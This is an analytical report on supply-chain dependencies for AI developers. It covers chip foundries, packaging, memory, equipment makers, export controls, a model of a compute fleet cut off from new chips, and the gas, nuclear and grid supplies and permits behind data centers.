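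Musk called his dates for Terafab "very aggressive" on an October call with investors and said only that volume production in late 2028 was possible, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. xAI built its data centers much faster than its competitors by using finished buildings, rented turbines and chips that already worked, but SpaceX has no similar shortcut to a good yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

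### The case for building it anyway

Musk argues mainly that existing manufacturers won't expand enough to supply his companies. The shortage is real. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, says Amazon, Microsoft and Google are struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their general-purpose processors. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) recounts how Intel canceled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity itself. Unlike a foundry, Terafab would also have customers from the start, because Tesla and SpaceX intend to use everything it makes.

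The project may also improve SpaceX's position with its suppliers before the factory makes any chips. TSMC is considering a site in Texas, which Culpan links to the Terafab talks. SpaceX would pay little if it left Grimes County early, so it can afford to begin the project partly to see what TSMC will offer.

The terawatt target is much harder to defend. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona and expects each new factory in Texas to cost at least $20 billion, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*. At that price, $16.8 billion would not pay for one complete factory, and $119 billion would pay for about six. Six factories could supply many cars and robots but could not produce fifty times the world's current output of AI chips.

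Even the initial phases would strain SpaceX's finances. In July capefearadvisors estimated that SpaceX could spend about $80 billion without endangering its credit rating, and that Terafab and SpaceX's other projects would need at least that much by about 2029. Electrek suspected that Musk had announced Terafab mainly to attract investors before SpaceX went public. Construction in Grimes County makes that less likely, though SpaceX has spent only a small part of the announced sum.

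### Whether owning the factory removes a chokepoint

If SpaceX managed to run Terafab with Intel's process, it could make chips there even if TSMC and Samsung refused its orders. It would depend instead on Intel and the companies that make chipmaking machines, which are one stage further up the supply chain.

These suppliers have the most leverage before production starts. If ASML refused to deliver its machines in 2027, Terafab could not make advanced chips, and Tesla would have to keep buying from Samsung and TSMC. Once the factory was running, a refusal would do harm more slowly. If Intel withdrew, SpaceX would still have the recipe and the machines, but it would lose help with yield and access to Intel's next process, so its chips would fall behind over several years. The toolmakers could do damage sooner by withholding parts and service.

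TSMC would keep much more leverage over SpaceX if it managed Terafab than if Musk did, because it could halt production by withdrawing its staff. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would no longer stop the factory directly, however. Musk's insistence on running the factory himself makes the project riskier, but SpaceX would gain little independence without it.

Either version would give American authorities more control than they have over a factory in Taiwan. The federal government also owns about a tenth of Intel, which would supply SpaceX's manufacturing process. Nvidia, SpaceX's main chip supplier, owns part of Intel too, having invested $5 billion in it. Texas could delay the factory through the permits for its gas plants, as Mississippi could at Southaven.

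## The chip suppliers every case still depends on

If Terafab works, it could give SpaceX an alternative to TSMC, but not before 2028. Until then, the developers rely on mostly the same companies to make their accelerators. The table includes Nvidia's Vera Rubin because xAI has no accelerator of its own and the other four developers also use Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | Designer | Design-service firm | Foundry | Memory | Packaging |
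|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Google | Broadcom | TSMC | HBM | TSMC |
| TPU 8i | Google | MediaTek | TSMC | HBM | TSMC |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | Alchip | TSMC | HBM | TSMC, with Intel for some chips from 2027 |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | Not confirmed | TSMC | HBM from SK Hynix | TSMC, with Intel for later Maia chips |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | TSMC | HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung | Arranged through Broadcom |
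| Vera Rubin | Nvidia | None | TSMC | HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | TSMC |

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI can choose among design-service firms and, increasingly, among packagers, but none has a second foundry for its accelerator.

### TSMC's wafers

TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Georgia Asian Times' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). That share includes processors for phones and personal computers, which compete with accelerators for some of the same production lines.

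A new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that developing a new process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* reports that TSMC's capacity has grown by only mid-single-digit percentages a year since 2024, although its revenue rose 35 percent in 2025. Most of the extra revenue must therefore have come from fuller factories, higher prices and a shift to more expensive processes.

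TSMC is expanding much faster than before. It has nearly 20 chip and packaging plants in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It plans to start mass production at a new 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and at another a year later. It expects to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

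Samsung and Intel are the realistic alternatives to TSMC. Samsung has the contract for Tesla's AI6 chip, and Axios reports that Anthropic has discussed a chip with it too. Intel also wants to make chips for other companies, but its manufacturing processes have lagged in recent years, according to the same article. Wei says a customer choosing a foundry has to learn its process, run test chips and wait for it to prepare capacity, which he estimates takes about five years in all. He has an interest in making a move look hard, and a customer that chose a process already in production could probably move sooner. But it would still have to redo much of its design, so neither Samsung nor Intel could replace TSMC for a developer within a year.

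Making chips in the United States does not yet end the dependence on Taiwan, because TSMC sends most of the chips it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona by 2029, but TrendForce reported in May that TSMC's first packaging plant there was still under review.

### Packaging

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, estimates that TSMC will package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end AI accelerators shipped in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. In July Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. In October TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said TSMC would work with customers to ensure enough CoWoS capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

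Outside estimates of that capacity conflict. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry figures that TrendForce collected, and 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* gives a brokerage's forecast. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* relies on the Taiwanese press, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk.

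| Source | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, 2027 | Wafers a month, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 | 227,000 (target) | No figure |
| Chen | No figure | At least 200,000 | No figure |
| 聯合新聞網 | No figure | 180,000 at year-end | 220,000 |
| TecnoAndroid | 130,000 at year-end | No figure | 260,000 |

The highest figure for 2027 exceeds the brokerage's figure for the end of 2028, perhaps because some forecasters count work that TSMC sends to other packagers. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, and its figures imply that TSMC will package about 22.3 million accelerators that year, or roughly ten per wafer. At that rate, the gap of 47,000 wafers a month between the highest and lowest forecasts for 2027 equals nearly 6 million accelerators a year. Google planned to make just over half that many TPUs in 2026.

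Developers have more alternatives in packaging than in wafers. DIGITIMES expects ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and its American competitor Amkor to reach 20,000. Both will package server processors for AMD and Nvidia, freeing more of TSMC's lines for accelerators. Intel's EMIB-T method could handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, according to estimates in TecnoAndroid, or about a sixth of the capacity the article gives for TSMC. According to DIGITIMES, Amazon plans to use a version of EMIB for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to adopt EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU a year later.

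Wei said he welcomed Intel's packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. A developer that sends its packaging to Intel therefore depends less on TSMC for packaging but remains its customer for wafer fabrication, the more important stage.

### The suppliers around TSMC

Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62 percent of high-bandwidth memory shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 percent and Samsung 17 percent. Samsung has since begun shipping HBM4, so the shares have probably changed. A chip designer can switch among the three after testing each one's memory with its processor, but no fourth company could replace them in volume, though CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is trying to catch up. SK Hynix has TSMC make the logic die at the bottom of its HBM4 stacks, so a halt at TSMC would eventually reduce the memory supply too.

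The memory makers have used their position mainly to raise prices. Wei told investors he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, which means that memory sold for $100 costs $14 to make. TSMC's margin was 67.7 percent in the same quarter. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five because its customers could not survive the increase.

ASML, the sole maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, sold fewer than 50 of them in each of 2024 and 2025. It announced in July 2026 that it would expand production for 2028, according to an analyst on TSMC's call. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that had not yet made a working chip. If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep using the machines it owns, so the halt would affect new factories first. Waiting times for other chipmaking equipment used to be three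 to six months and are now as long as eight, Tom's Hardware reports. TSMC has stopped bargaining for discounts on this year's equipment so that it gets its tools on time.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA held roughly three-quarters of the market for chip design software in 2024. A developer that lost their tools could keep manufacturing a finished design but would struggle to complete the next one. In May 2025 the United States told all three companies to stop selling to China without a license, and it lifted the restriction in early July. Chinese companies make their own design software, but it is weakest for the most advanced processes. An American developer that lost one of the three suppliers could realistically replace it only with one of the other two.

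Broadcom is easier to replace over several years. MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip do similar work, and OpenAI's experience suggests that AI models can do part of it. But for now, Broadcom holds many of the reservations for wafers and memory. DIGITIMES estimates that Broadcom and MediaTek together will need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, about 18 percent of TSMC's total, largely because of Google's TPUs. If OpenAI left Broadcom, it would have to find a new design partner and reserve its own capacity at TSMC.

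### How TSMC rations its capacity

TSMC can slow a customer down by giving it fewer wafers than it asked for. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple still receive the most advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip designers at Annapurna have gained 3-nanometer capacity because they are sending more designs for manufacture. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall.

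These shifts show a benefit of custom chips that doesn't appear in a comparison of suppliers. A developer that buys only GPUs depends on how many wafers Nvidia gets and how Nvidia divides the finished chips among its customers. With its own design, the developer can also seek wafers directly from TSMC, though it still competes with Nvidia for them.

TSMC also uses price to ration its capacity. In October 2026 TrendForce, citing supply-chain sources and local media, reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent. TSMC has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware reports that wafer prices for advanced processes may rise 5 to 10 percent in 2027, and that customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay a premium that raises some costs by as much as 25 percent.

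The CoWoS increase alone would not stop any of the large developers. Memory made up about two-thirds of component costs at the end of 2025, and the remaining third covered processor dies as well as packaging. A 20 percent increase in packaging prices would therefore have added less than 7 percent to total component costs, and probably much less. Chip companies with smaller budgets might struggle to pay the premiums for extra capacity.

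Wei checks customers' forecasts before he decides how much to build. He told investors in July that every customer tells him the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If five companies each expect to win half of the market, their combined orders will be far too large. TSMC therefore talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips and checks the buildings, locations and racks of their data centers to see how far along they are. In October ServerNews, citing The Register, reported that TSMC was sending specialists to assess construction and the availability of electricity at data centers in the United States.

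TSMC makes these checks to avoid building factories for chips that would sit in a warehouse, but they also connect a developer's power supply to its future chip supply. If TSMC's specialists found that several large sites would open two years late, TSMC might plan less capacity for everyone. It could also favor a customer whose sites were ready, although it has not said that it does. A developer with its own power plant might then improve its position at TSMC as well as its electricity supply.

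### Who pays for TSMC's caution

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026) that TSMC's reluctance to build factories was already hurting the whole AI industry. TSMC increased its capital spending sharply in 2021 but then kept it roughly flat, and spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT set off a surge of investment by cloud companies. Because factories take years to build, Thompson traces the current shortage to those decisions. He quotes Wei, who said a cloud company had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that it had planned its own power supply five or six years earlier.

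Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational because nearly all of a foundry's costs come from its factories and equipment, and those costs don't fall if customers disappear. By building less, TSMC reduces its risk of having idle factories but increases the risk that its customers lose sales because they can't get enough chips.

An example shows why TSMC and its customers would choose differently about building a factory. Suppose the factory costs $20 billion and has a 60 percent chance of strong demand. It would earn TSMC $30 billion over its life if demand were strong and $5 billion if it were weak. The expected return is $20 billion (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5), which only covers the cost, so TSMC has no financial reason to take the risk. If strong demand would also bring its customers $60 billion in profit, they would miss out on an average of $36 billion (0.6 × 60) if TSMC did not build.

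Thompson says customers can't solve this by pleading with TSMC, because only the fear of losing business to Samsung or Intel would make it build more. The competitor's factories would also add supply. But no single customer wants to go first, because moving a chip to another foundry takes years and may produce a worse chip, while the benefit of stronger competition goes to everyone.

TSMC's later decisions partly counter this argument. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and by July it had raised that to $60 billion to $64 billion. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion in 2027 and UBS $90 billion. It also notes that TSMC usually had only four or five new factory buildings under construction at a time. TSMC increased its spending before either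 competitor had taken much of its AI business, but Wei says he considers competition whenever he plans capacity, so the threat may have influenced the increase somewhat.

The loss Thompson describes may also be smaller than he suggests, because some of the chips TSMC didn't make would have sat idle for lack of finished data centers. Microsoft has had chips it could not plug in, and by mid-2026 builders had started only half of the American data centers due to open that year. Customers can also take on part of the risk by paying in advance, as they did in 2024. Thompson is right that they bear much of the loss from TSMC's caution, but competition isn't the only thing that can change that. His argument still holds for the next two years, because Wei expects the new spending to add little capacity before 2028.

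### Which governments control the supply

Five governments have legal powers over different stages of chip production.

| Government | What it can withhold | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's chips and its newest processes | Export licenses under the Foreign Trade Act; approval of large investments abroad |
| United States | Design software, American chipmaking tools and many foreign goods made with them | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it |
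| Netherlands | ASML's machines | National export licenses, which European Union law permits |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory and the technology to make it | Foreign Trade Act; a law protecting industrial technology |
| China | Rare earths, gallium and other materials | Export Control Law of 2020 |

The United States can restrict chip supply most widely because its rules can cover a product made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used American technology. In May 2020 it applied such a rule to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company that September. Huawei used its stockpiled chips for a time, but its phone business shrank severely. The United States also has some influence over ASML, because a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for ASML's most advanced machines.

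Export rules are a poor tool for restraining an American developer at home. They can block chips meant for a data center that Microsoft builds abroad, but a shipment from TSMC to Texas is an import. To stop it, the government would need other powers, such as those a president can claim in a national emergency, and the developer would probably challenge their use in court.

The government can also influence TSMC with money. The Business Times' *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* reports that the possible Texas campus depends on Congress extending a 35 percent tax credit due to expire at the end of 2026. For a $20 billion factory, the credit could be worth up to $7 billion. American customers have influence too, since North America provides more than three-quarters of TSMC's wafer revenue.

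Taiwan could refuse to license exports to the United States, but it relies on American weapons and support against China. It has used chips in a diplomatic dispute with a weaker country, announcing restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in September 2025 and suspending them within days. The Dutch and South Korean governments could do serious damage by withholding machines or memory, but they would struggle to target one developer, because ASML's machines serve all of TSMC's customers and HBM makers sell to several chip companies whose products many developers use.

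China's controls on materials are similarly imprecise. In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths that would have reached foreign chipmakers, then suspended them the next month. A year later TSMC was in early talks with equipment suppliers about tools that use fewer rare-earth parts, according to a Reuters report cited by Observer. China also poses a more direct threat than export licensing because, as Thompson points out, its missiles could destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan without an invasion.

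### A million accelerators and no new deliveries

If a developer has one million accelerators and can obtain no more, its fleet will shrink as chips fail. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs. Those 220 faults imply a rough annual failure rate of 9 percent. The rate of permanent losses is probably lower, because technicians can repair or restart some faulty GPUs.

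If *f* is the annual failure rate, the number of working accelerators after *t* years is

*N* = 1,000,000 × (1 − *f*)^*t*

A rival starts with an identical fleet and keeps buying chips. TSMC forecast in January that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by 50-odd percent a year for five years, and Wei said in July that growth would be stronger. Revenue is only a rough guide to the size of a fleet, so the table shows one rival whose fleet grows by 50 percent a year and another whose fleet doubles every year. The rivals' figures exclude failed chips and count each newer chip as the number of today's accelerators it equals.

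| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with no deliveries | 910,000 | 754,000 |
| Rival growing 50 percent a year | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |
| Developer's fleet as a share of that rival's | 61 percent | 22 percent |
| Rival doubling every year | 2 million | 8 million |
| Developer's fleet as a share of that rival's | 46 percent | 9 percent |

In absolute terms, the developer loses about a quarter of its computing power in three years. A training run that once took the whole fleet 90 days would then take about 119. The developer could still train and run large models, and better software might let it do more with each chip.

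The developer's relative position is far worse, and chip failures explain little of the change. Even if no chips failed, the developer would have only 12.5 percent of the computing power of the rival that doubles its computing power every year. A cutoff would therefore hurt most if the developer needed to keep up with competitors to attract customers and investors. It would do much less to stop the developer from using a dangerous model it had already trained.

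The result also depends on the rival continuing to receive chips. If an earthquake or a blockade closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, both fleets would soon stop growing, and the two companies would stay nearly equal for as long as their chips failed at the same rate. The biggest existing fleets would keep their lead, since smaller developers could not buy the chips they needed to catch up.

TSMC alone could not easily impose this kind of cutoff on one developer. If it refused to make TPUs, Google could buy Nvidia GPUs that TSMC had made, or rent them from another cloud company. To prevent this, TSMC would have to persuade Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies to refuse Google as well, and each of them would lose sales. A government could forbid all of these companies from supplying Google at the same time.

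## The power suppliers and permits every case still depends on

No company dominates electricity the way TSMC dominates advanced chips, so a developer can choose among utilities, reactor owners and gas plants. Whichever it chooses, it still needs equipment and fuel from outside suppliers and permits from public authorities. The table covers the power plants that developers own, the gas plants planned for their data centers and their main nuclear agreements. Capacities are in megawatts.

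| Supply | Owner | Fuel | Operating | Being built or restarted | Contracted or planned | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Quantum, Texas | Google | Solar | 640, if it opened in June 2026 as planned | – | – | Yes |
| Google: Meitner, Texas | Google | Wind, solar, gas | – | – | About 1,490 | Yes |
| Google: Duane Arnold, Iowa | NextEra | Nuclear | – | 615 | – | Yes |
| Google: Kairos | Kairos Power | Nuclear | – | – | Up to 500 | Yes |
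| Amazon: Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Talen and a cooperative | Nuclear | Up to 1,920, in full by 2032 | – | – | Yes |
| Amazon: Cascade, Washington | Energy Northwest | Nuclear | – | – | Up to 960 | Yes |
| Amazon: Dominion project, Virginia | To be decided | Nuclear | – | – | At least 300 | Yes |
| Amazon: Indiana | Affiliate of NIPSCO | Gas, with batteries | – | – | About 3,000 | Yes |
| Amazon: Sunstone, Oregon | Amazon | Solar | – | – | 1,200 | Yes |
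| Microsoft: Crane, Pennsylvania | Constellation | Nuclear | – | 835 | – | Yes |
| Microsoft: West Texas | Chevron and partners | Gas | – | – | About 2,500 | None planned |
| OpenAI: Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Gas | About 360, mainly as backup | – | – | Yes |
| OpenAI: Pike County, Ohio | To be decided; SB Energy would operate it | Gas | – | – | 9,200 | Not confirmed |
| xAI: Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI and rental companies | Gas | About 198 | – | – | Yes |
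| xAI: Southaven, Mississippi | xAI and rental companies | Gas | 1,775 in July 2026, all temporary | About 1,240, as replacements | 1,900 | None in May 2026 |

The six nuclear projects could supply about 5,130 megawatts, but only Susquehanna's reactors, which account for 37 percent of that total, are running. They had supplied the grid for decades before Amazon signed its contract, so none of the six agreements has yet added nuclear generation. Crane and Duane Arnold would add 1,450 megawatts if their restarts succeed, and the remaining 1,760 megawatts depend on unbuilt reactors.

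Private power for AI currently comes mostly from gas. The gas turbines at Southaven, Colossus 1 and Abilene can produce about 2,300 megawatts, three-quarters of it at Southaven.

### Turbines sold years ahead

GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, expects to have at least 130 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026). In late 2025 the company aimed to produce about 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. At that rate, delivering 130 gigawatts would take more than five years.

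Buyers are paying much more for a place in the queue. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to rise almost 50 percent from 2025 to 2026. Only about a fifth of its roughly 100 gas-equipment customers operate data centers. GE Vernova could therefore turn away one AI developer and sell the turbine to a utility, whereas Broadcom would struggle to replace a customer the size of Google.

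Siemens Energy has orders worth €164 billion, nearly four times its annual revenue, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026). According to the Turkish article *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026), its gas orders rose by 45.9 percent to €32.8 billion in the year to September, and customers' advance payments and capacity reservations helped nearly double its cash flow. Chip buyers reserve capacity at TSMC in much the same way. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the third main turbine maker, is upgrading its production.

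Developers have some choice outside these three companies. xAI ordered its five largest turbines from Doosan Enerbility of South Korea. But different turbine makers may still share suppliers, because two American companies, Precision Castparts and Howmet, cast many of the blades that withstand the hottest gas.

A turbine maker keeps some influence over its customers after delivery. The hottest parts of a turbine that runs continuously commonly need a major inspection after three or four years, and the owner usually buys replacement parts from the manufacturer. Servicing makes up $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion order book. If the manufacturer refused to service a private power plant, the plant would keep running at first, then lose one turbine after another as parts wore out.

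### Engines and fuel cells as substitutes

A developer that can't get a large turbine can combine many smaller machines. Google chose Caterpillar piston engines for Meitner, and xAI is installing converted jet engines at Southaven. If each engine produced 2.5 megawatts, a one-gigawatt site would need 400 of them, plus spares. Crews can install them in stages and repair one without stopping the rest, but have far more machines to maintain.

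Fuel cells, which Bloom Energy sells to data centers, make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit very little nitrogen oxide, which can make an air permit easier to get, but the builder of Nebius' New Jersey site for Microsoft still had trouble with permits for them. The cells also wear out and must be replaced every few years, so the developer depends on the manufacturer.

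Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, has questioned whether some data center installations are a sensible way to generate power if they cause noise and pollution. The news agency dpa could not establish which kind of equipment he meant, and he has a commercial interest because his company sells large turbines. His objection is still reasonable where many small generators stand close to houses.

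These machines make a developer less dependent on turbine makers, but they all run on gas, so the developer is just as dependent on a pipeline.

### Transformers and Chinese equipment

A private power plant needs transformers and switchgear even if it never connects to the grid. Switchgear isolates a faulty cable or machine so the rest of the site can keep running.

The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that imports would meet about 80 percent of American demand for large power transformers that year, and that buyers were waiting around two and a half years for delivery. GE Vernova is buying Trench, a German company that already supplies it with high-voltage components, to own more of this supply chain, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. Trench has nearly $5 billion of orders, about three and a half times its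 annual revenue, and some are for the 2030s. GE Vernova expects to complete the purchase in late 2027.

Chinese manufacturers could relieve some of the shortage. China is the largest producer of both transformers and the special steel used in their cores, while the United States has only one producer of that steel, Cleveland-Cliffs. But Beijing could restrict exports, as it has done with gallium, and Washington could block imports. President Trump signed an order in May 2020 that let the government ban power-grid equipment from foreign adversaries, and President Biden suspended it in January 2021.

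Some developers may eventually use solid-state transformers, which replace much of the steel and copper with power electronics. ServerNews reports that a large cloud company has ordered a 6-megawatt unit from GE Vernova. A one-gigawatt data center would need about 167 such units, so the order is still an experiment.

Transformers last for decades, so withholding new ones would delay a developer's next site without affecting its current one, unless a transformer there failed and the owner had no spare.

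### How much gas a data center burns in a day

A one-gigawatt site running at full power uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. Each kilowatt-hour is equal to 3,412 British thermal units (Btu) of energy, and a cubic foot of pipeline gas releases about 1,037 Btu when it burns. If *P* is the site's demand in gigawatts and *η* is the share of the gas's energy that the plant turns into electricity, the site's daily gas use in billions of cubic feet is

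*V* = 0.079 × *P* / *η*

| Equipment | Typical efficiency | Gas for one gigawatt, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 54 percent | 0.15 billion cubic feet |
| Fuel cells | 50 percent | 0.16 billion cubic feet |
| Piston engines | 42 percent | 0.19 billion cubic feet |
| Small turbines | 35 percent | 0.23 billion cubic feet |

A combined-cycle plant is the most efficient type of gas plant because it uses the heat of a gas turbine's exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine, but it takes longer to build. A developer that chooses small turbines for speed burns about 50% more gas for the same amount of electricity.

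The United States produces more than 100 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day, so one site makes little difference to national supply. Local pipeline capacity is more likely to be the limit. At 54 percent efficiency, the 9.2-gigawatt plant planned in Ohio would burn about 1.35 billion cubic feet a day, roughly what a large interstate pipeline carries.

Almost none of this gas can be stored on site. Ten miles of 24-inch pipe at 800 pounds per square inch holds about 10 million cubic feet, which would last an efficient one-gigawatt plant 1.7 hours. The turbines would stop sooner because they need gas at high pressure. Trucks could deliver compressed gas, but a typical large trailer holds about 350,000 cubic feet, so one would have to arrive every three and a half minutes.

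Gas takes up about one six-hundredth as much space when liquefied. Some gas utilities keep tanks that hold the equivalent of a billion cubic feet, enough for nearly a week at the same site, but a developer would need more permits, equipment to turn the liquid back into gas and room for the tank. Diesel is simpler for turbines and engines that can burn both fuels. At 40 percent efficiency, the site would use 1.5 million gallons of diesel a day, or about 165 truckloads.

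If a pipeline closed, an off-grid data center without a second fuel would lose power within an hour or two, and one with a full set of diesel tanks might last a few days. In February 2021 a severe cold spell cut Texas gas production by almost half. Gas-fired power stations lost their fuel, and millions of homes went without electricity.

A pipeline company would find it hard to use this power deliberately against one developer. The Natural Gas Act bars interstate pipelines from discriminating unduly between customers and from abandoning a service without FERC's approval. The Texas Railroad Commission regulates pipelines that operate only within the state, and it puts homes and hospitals ahead of industrial users in a shortage. A developer that leaves the electric grid therefore comes under another set of regulators, who decide who gets fuel in an emergency.

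### Reactor fuel and licenses

A reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, and its operator usually replaces about a third of the fuel each time. If deliveries ended the day after a refueling, the reactor could run normally until the next one was due and then for a while longer at falling power. At a plant with two reactors that refuel in alternate years, the first would run short within a year and the second up to a year later. Operators also order fuel well in advance and often keep some in reserve.

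Russia, which supplied about a fifth of the enrichment that American reactor owners bought in 2024, restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States that November. No American reactor closed as a result, even though the United States has only one large commercial enrichment plant. Uranium buyers had time to draw on stocks and turn to European suppliers, whereas a comparable interruption to a gas pipeline would have shut down power plants the same day.

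The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can stop a reactor much faster than a fuel supplier can. The developer's servers would stay on, though, as at Susquehanna and Crane, because all six projects deliver or would deliver their power through the grid.

### What it costs to do without the grid

The grid gives a data center access to hundreds of generators, so it can continue when one of them fails. An off-grid site has to buy its own spares. Suppose a one-gigawatt site uses 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95 percent of the time. With exactly ten turbines, the chance that all ten are working is

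0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent

A site that needs ten turbines to meet its demand would be short of power 40 percent of the time if the developer bought only ten. Twelve turbines would reduce that to about 2 percent of the time, or 171 hours a year. Fourteen would reduce it to less than four hours a year, but the developer would have to buy 40 percent more capacity than the site needs. In July, xAI had about a third more capacity than Colossus 2's estimated peak demand.

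This calculation assumes that the turbines fail independently. If they all use the same pipeline, a pipeline failure would stop the spare turbines too. A grid connection would help in that case because it could bring in power from plants elsewhere.

A grid connection gives public authorities more control over a data center. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, explains that a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new electricity users to accept being cut off in an emergency. They must also pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and show that they control their site. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) adds that they must tell ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, about their backup generators. An off-grid site avoids these rules but has no grid power to fall back on when its own plant fails.

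### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Electricity customers have worried that they will pay for power plants and lines built for data centers. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised at the White House to prevent this (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), each company will "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for its data centers and pay for the grid upgrades they require. It will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment reserved for it even if it doesn't use them. The companies also promised to hire and train local workers and, where possible, to make their backup generators available when the grid is short of power.

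McDermott's *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the pledge nonbinding and predicts that it will encourage behind-the-meter projects. A developer that pays the full cost of its generation anyway gives up less by putting the plant next to its data center, and it may avoid paying for new transmission lines. The pledge doesn't require on-site generation, though. A company can meet the first promise by buying from a new plant on the grid, and it can hardly offer its backup generators to the grid without a connection.

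*Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that energy market experts doubted the pledge would protect customers. Their doubt is justified as long as nobody can enforce the pledge. A state regulator can make the same promise binding by writing it into a utility's rates, as Ohio has done for minimum charges. A developer that doesn't use a utility would not pay those rates, so stricter rates could give developers a reason to leave the grid.

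### The Texas pause and the sites it missed

In June 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott called for new data centers to add generation to the grid and cover their own connection costs, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. On August 3 he went further, ordering an audit of every data center seeking a connection from ERCOT and saying none could move forward until it was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the queue at 474 gigawatts, with about 90 percent of the requests from data centers. The total is more than five times the grid's record demand, although the state's chief utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, expects that much of the requested load will never arrive.

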